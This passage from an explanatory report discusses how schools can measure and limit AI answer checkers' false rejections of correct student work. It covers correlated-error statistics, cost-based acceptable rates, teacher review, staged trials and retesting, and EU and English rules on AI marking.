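The correlation of 0.3 is an assumption, but not an extreme one. The Munich error counts by task imply a correlation of roughly 0.2, at which the 600 answers would give as much information as 125 independent answers. That estimate covers all kinds of faulty feedback, so the correlation for false rejections alone could be higher or lower.

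The remedy is to test more questions with fewer answers each. These are different ways to arrange 600 correct answers, again with a correlation of 0.3:

| Questions | Answers per question | Worth about | Upper limit if the checker rejects none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 20 | 90 | 3.3% |
| 60 | 10 | 160 | 1.9% |
| 120 | 5 | 270 | 1.1% |
| 300 | 2 | 460 | 0.7% |

Collecting more answers to the same 30 questions hardly helps. With a correlation of 0.3, they give no more information than 100 independent answers (30/0.3), however many students respond.

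The correction is only approximate, especially when there are very few rejections. With more rejections, testers can avoid assuming a correlation by resampling whole questions. They draw 30 questions at random from the 30 in the test, allowing repeats, and calculate the false rejection rate for that draw. After a few thousand draws, the middle 95% of the rates gives an interval that accounts for the clustering. This doesn't work when the checker rejected no correct answers, because every draw then gives a rate of zero.

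Results by question also help a school decide what to do next. A checker might reject 12 of the 600 correct answers, or 2%. If those 12 are spread over 12 questions, the cause is probably general, such as the prompt or the model. If they all belong to one question, the checker rejected 60% of the correct answers to it, and a teacher may be able to fix the problem by adding a line to the reference solution.

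Two rejections of correct answers to the same question can happen by chance. If errors are independent and the model rejects 2% of correct answers, about 6% of questions with 20 correct answers each would have two or more rejections, or around two questions in a test of 30 questions. Only 0.7% would have three or more, so three rejections on the same question are a good reason for a teacher to look at it.

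### What a rate means for students

Even a low false rejection rate can affect many students, because each student answers many questions. If the rate is $r$ and errors are independent, a student with $k$ correct answers has a $1-(1-r)^k$ chance of having at least one marked wrong. At a rate of 2%, a student with 20 correct answers has a 33% chance.

| False rejection rate | At least one in 20 correct answers | At least one in 100 correct answers | Expected in a class of 30 with 20 correct answers each |
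|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 10% | 39% | 3 |
| 1% | 18% | 63% | 6 |
| 2% | 33% | 87% | 12 |
| 5% | 64% | 99% | 30 |

If the model rejected 2% of correct answers, most students would have at least one correct answer marked wrong during a term of regular homework, and a teacher should expect complaints.

If the errors aren't independent, fewer students are affected, but each of them has many more correct answers rejected. Suppose one student in 20 uses a method from another school system, and the checker rejects 40% of that student's correct answers and none of anyone else's. The overall rate is still 2%, but the affected students have, on average, 8 of their 20 correct answers marked wrong. A school that looks only at the overall rate can't distinguish this case from one with independent errors.

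### Setting an acceptable rate

How many false rejections a school should tolerate depends on what they cost, how many wrong answers the checker accepts, and what students would get without it. Let $c_r$ be the cost of a false rejection, $c_a$ the cost of a false acceptance, and $B$ the most that errors may cost per answer before the checker stops being worthwhile. With $p$ for the share of answers that are correct and $a$ for the false acceptance rate, as before, the highest acceptable false rejection rate is

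$$r_{\max} = \frac{B - (1-p)\,a\,c_a}{p\,c_r}.$$

Both kinds of error can be measured in lost time. Suppose a false rejection leads to 5 minutes of needless rework for a student, a false acceptance leads to 10 minutes of reteaching later, and the school considers immediate feedback worth 30 lost minutes per 100 answers. If 80 of the 100 answers are correct and the checker accepts 10% of the 20 wrong ones, the two false acceptances take 20 minutes. The remaining 10 minutes allow two false rejections among the 80 correct answers, so the highest acceptable false rejection rate is 2.5%. If the checker accepted 15% of the wrong answers, false acceptances alone would take all 30 minutes, and the school should turn it down even if it never rejected a correct answer.

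The relative harm of the two errors also helps in choosing between two prompts. If 80% of answers are correct and both errors are equally harmful, a stricter prompt has to reduce the false acceptance rate by more than 4 percentage points for every point it adds to the false rejection rate. If a false acceptance is twice as harmful, the reduction has to be more than 2 points. Jin and Chen's explain-and-fix prompt cut GPT-4o's false acceptance rate by 2.4 points but raised its false rejection rate by 47 points, so it would be worthwhile in such a class only if a false acceptance were nearly 80 times as harmful as a false rejection.

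The harm assigned to each kind of error is a guess, and the experiments on learners don't settle which kind does more. A school can try several values. If the checker passes whether a false acceptance is counted as half as harmful as a false rejection or three times as harmful, the exact figure doesn't matter.

A low average can also be unfair, because the checker may still reject many correct answers in one group, so each group of answers needs its own limit. For ungraded practice where students get a second attempt and can appeal, upper limits of 2% overall and 10% for any group seem like a reasonable starting point. These limits are a judgment, and no experiment has established the rate at which students stop trusting a checker. Meeting even the 10% limit requires about 30 correct answers in each group with no rejections, and more if answers to the same question are correlated. For graded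 work, any rate above zero is hard to justify if nobody reviews the rejected answers.

### Reading every rejected answer

A teacher can find every false rejection by rereading only the answers that the checker marked incorrect. In the invented example of 1,000 answers, this means reading 220 answers to find the 40 false rejections.

At 30 seconds an answer, marking all 1,000 by hand would take 8 hours and 20 minutes. The table shows how long it takes to reread only the rejected ones, with the same error rates of 5% and 10%:

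| Correct answers per 1,000 | "Incorrect" verdicts | Time to reread them | Answers read per false rejection found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 475 | 3 h 58 min | 19 |
| 800 | 220 | 1 h 50 min | 5.5 |
| 900 | 135 | 1 h 8 min | 3 |
| 960 | 84 | 42 min | 1.75 |

Rereading is quickest in strong classes. In a weak class it takes nearly half as long as marking everything, and most of that time is spent on answers that really are wrong.

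A teacher may see a false rejection and still not correct it. Wonkhe's *AI marking could cost universities their get out of jail free card* (2026) quotes a January 2026 working paper in which Ofqual, the exam regulator for England, warns that people who check AI marks may be anchored by them. The Greek experiment described earlier found this anchoring effect for marks that were too harsh. If the teacher overlooks one false rejection in ten, a false rejection rate of 5% falls to 0.5% instead of zero.

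Hiding the verdict should help. The software could mix the 220 rejected answers with 80 randomly chosen accepted ones and have the teacher mark all 300 without knowing which are which. This adds 40 minutes. It also gives the school some information about false acceptances, since about 2 of the 80 accepted answers would be wrong. The same working paper notes that there is "no efficiency gain" if a person properly reviews every response. Rereading only the rejections avoids that problem but leaves most of the false acceptances undetected.

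Some exam organisations save more time by having people check only the answers the model is least confident about. The e-Assessment Association's *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update* describes a project that did this and reached more than 91% agreement with benchmark marks over tens of thousands of responses. The association, an industry body, doesn't separate false rejections from other disagreements. Checkers also reject some correct answers repeatedly, and a confidence threshold may not send those answers to a person.

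During practice, students want results immediately, but a teacher can't reread an answer within seconds. The software could show accepted answers at once and label the rest "not matched yet" until the teacher has checked them. Students can then move on without being told they are wrong, though some will lose the chance to correct a real mistake while the problem is fresh.

### From offline test to classroom

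A school can introduce a checker in stages, so that students see its verdicts only after it has passed the earlier ones.

| Stage | Who sees the verdicts | Reason to move on |
|---|---|---|
| Offline test | Testers | The upper limits are below the school's chosen rates, overall and for each group |
| People playing students | The people in the role | Nobody meets an unexplained rejection, and appeals reach a teacher |
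| Shadow trial | School staff | Results on current work are close to those of the offline test |
| Supervised use | Students, who can appeal | Audits find no new group or question with many rejections |
| Retest after a change | Testers | The new version is no worse on any group |

The offline test should match the finished product, so a school whose checker won't have reference solutions would learn little from a test that supplies them. Durham University doesn't release the solutions to its physics exams, so Yeadon and colleagues had five models mark answers to 771 of the exam questions without the solutions. The models' marks were off by about 22% of the marks available.

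#### People playing students

A test set of single answers doesn't cover students who ask follow-up questions, try again or argue, so the conversation needs a separate test. In *Beyond Final Answers*, Gupta, Reddig and colleagues (2025) generated college algebra problems with an existing tutoring system and compared the solutions of five OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to o1-preview, with the system's own. The models got 85.5% of the final answers right. Human evaluators then played students asking each model for help. Of these dialogues, 90% showed good teaching support, but only 56.6% were entirely correct.

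Part of the gap between 85.5% and 56.6% arises because a dialogue contains many statements, and one mistake means it is no longer error-free. If a dialogue had ten replies and each was correct 94.5% of the time, independently of the others, about 57% of dialogues would be free of errors. The models may therefore have been at least as accurate in each reply as they were at solving problems. But the whole dialogue is what matters to a student, because a mistake in the fourth reply can undo a correct verdict in the first.

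These errors included more than false rejections, and the models are about two years old, but the method is still useful. A few colleagues can play students who, for example, give a correct answer by another method, defend it after a rejection, or give in and change it. They should also try what students do by accident, such as submitting a blank answer or a photograph of the wrong page. A few dozen conversations are far too few to estimate a rate, but they can reveal software faults that affect everyone, such as a missing table or an appeal button that doesn't work.

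#### The shadow trial

In a shadow trial, the checker marks real work but students see only the teacher's marks. The teacher should mark the work before seeing the checker's verdicts. This takes little extra time, since the teacher would have marked the work anyway, but someone has to record a mark for each answer and look into the disagreements. A second teacher should also reread some of the answers that both the teacher and the checker rejected, in case both missed a valid method.

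The trial has to last long enough to cover a good range of questions. If a class of 30 gets ten homework questions a week and 80% of the answers are correct, the school has 1,440 correct answers to 60 questions after six weeks. With a within-question correlation of 0.3, these provide about as much information as 180 independent answers, so even a trial without a single false rejection would support only the claim that the false rejection rate is below 1.6%.

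Adding a second class that does the same homework doubles the marking but raises the 180 only to about 190. Running the trial for another six weeks, with 60 new questions, raises the 180 to about 365 and lowers the limit to 0.8%. Schools that share a checker could gain as much by pooling results from different homework.

#### Supervised use

Students should first see the model's verdicts on ungraded work. They should have a simple way to object to every rejection, such as a button labelled "I think this is right". Objections should go to a teacher, since the same model would often repeat its mistake. Students shouldn't lose an attempt or drop back to easier questions while they wait, or many will decide that objecting isn't worth the trouble.

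Many students never appeal, so the teacher should also reread a random sample of rejections each week. If the checker has rejected three students' correct answers to the same question, the school can stop it from rejecting any answers to that question until someone fixes the cause.

#### Retesting after a change

A new model or prompt can fix some rejections and cause others, so testers should compare the two versions answer by answer. Suppose the old version rejected 9 of 600 correct answers and the new one rejects 18. The new version accepts 3 of the 9 answers rejected earlier but rejects 12 that the old one accepted. If the change made no real difference, these 15 changed verdicts should split about evenly, and a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would occur by chance only about 3.5% of the time. The comparison therefore gives evidence that the new version is worse, even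 though the intervals around the two rejection rates overlap.

That calculation also assumes that errors are independent, so testers should check whether most of the 12 new rejections come from one question. They should also run the old version a second time to see how many verdicts change without an update.

Suppliers sometimes update models without telling customers, so schools may not know when to retest. Running a set of about 50 answers each week, including every past false rejection, takes a few minutes and may reveal an unannounced update.

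### What the rules require

None of the main rules on AI marking in the EU or England specifically requires a developer to report false rejections.

The EU's AI Act classes systems intended to evaluate learning outcomes as high-risk, which brings extra obligations for developers and users. For stand-alone systems in education, these obligations don't apply until 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* by the law firm Cuatrecasas. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that the law postponing them took effect on 27 July 2026.

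Once the obligations start, Article 15 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, will require providers to declare their systems' accuracy and the metrics they used. It doesn't prescribe a metric for marking, so a provider might publish overall accuracy but not a false rejection rate.

In England, exam boards may not use AI as the sole marker of students' work. Ofqual told them this in September 2023, partly because its rules call for human judgment and partly because bias, inaccuracy and a lack of transparency could make marking unfair (Ofqual, 2024). Ofqual published a new version of its policy on 16 July 2026, but the regulatory approach "remains the same", according to BATOD's *Update to Ofqual’s approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*.

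Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work* explains that the rule also applies when a school or college marks assessments for one of the awarding body's qualifications, and that Ofqual defines an assessor as a person. The rule doesn't cover ordinary homework and practice, because Ofqual regulates qualifications. It also doesn't cover many rule-based checkers, because Ofqual doesn't count computer marking as AI if human experts set the marking rules and the system can't go beyond them. The 2024 policy sets no maximum error rate for AI that assists a human marker.

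The Department for Education's product safety standards apply more directly to classroom software. The guidance, *Generative AI*, last updated on 19 January 2026, lists automated marking as a use case. Under the guidance, suppliers should back their claims with "robust and transparent evidence", test with a realistic range of users, test new versions for safety before release and provide a formal way to complain about safety problems. Developers should also avoid products that express unjustified confidence, a standard that could apply to a checker that firmly rejects a correct answer. But the guidance doesn't mention marking errors, so a supplier could follow it without measuring false rejections.

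Some of these expectations may become stricter. The department is consulting on a certification scheme for education technology, which it would run itself, and ministers have said that taking part may become a legal requirement if too few companies join. Lucas (2026) reports in *Ed tech certification scheme* that certification would depend on whether a product meets safety requirements, so a certificate wouldn't necessarily show a school how accurately a checker marks.

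Universities have another reason to keep records of who marked what. In England and Wales, the body that reviews student complaints can't overrule academic judgment, but it can examine how a mark was decided. Wonkhe argues that a university could lose this protection if an academic merely signs off an AI's mark, because whether an expert formed a view of the work is a question of fact. This argument hasn't been tested for AI marking. In the closest case, a student claimed that AI had written the feedback on a dissertation, and the reviewers gave more weight to the marker's account than to a detection tool.

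Until the rules require more, schools can use the contract to ask for the number of correct and wrong answers the supplier tested, how many of each the checker accepted, the same counts by question and answer type, and the model version and date. The contract should also require the supplier to give notice before changing the model, so that the school has time to repeat its own test.
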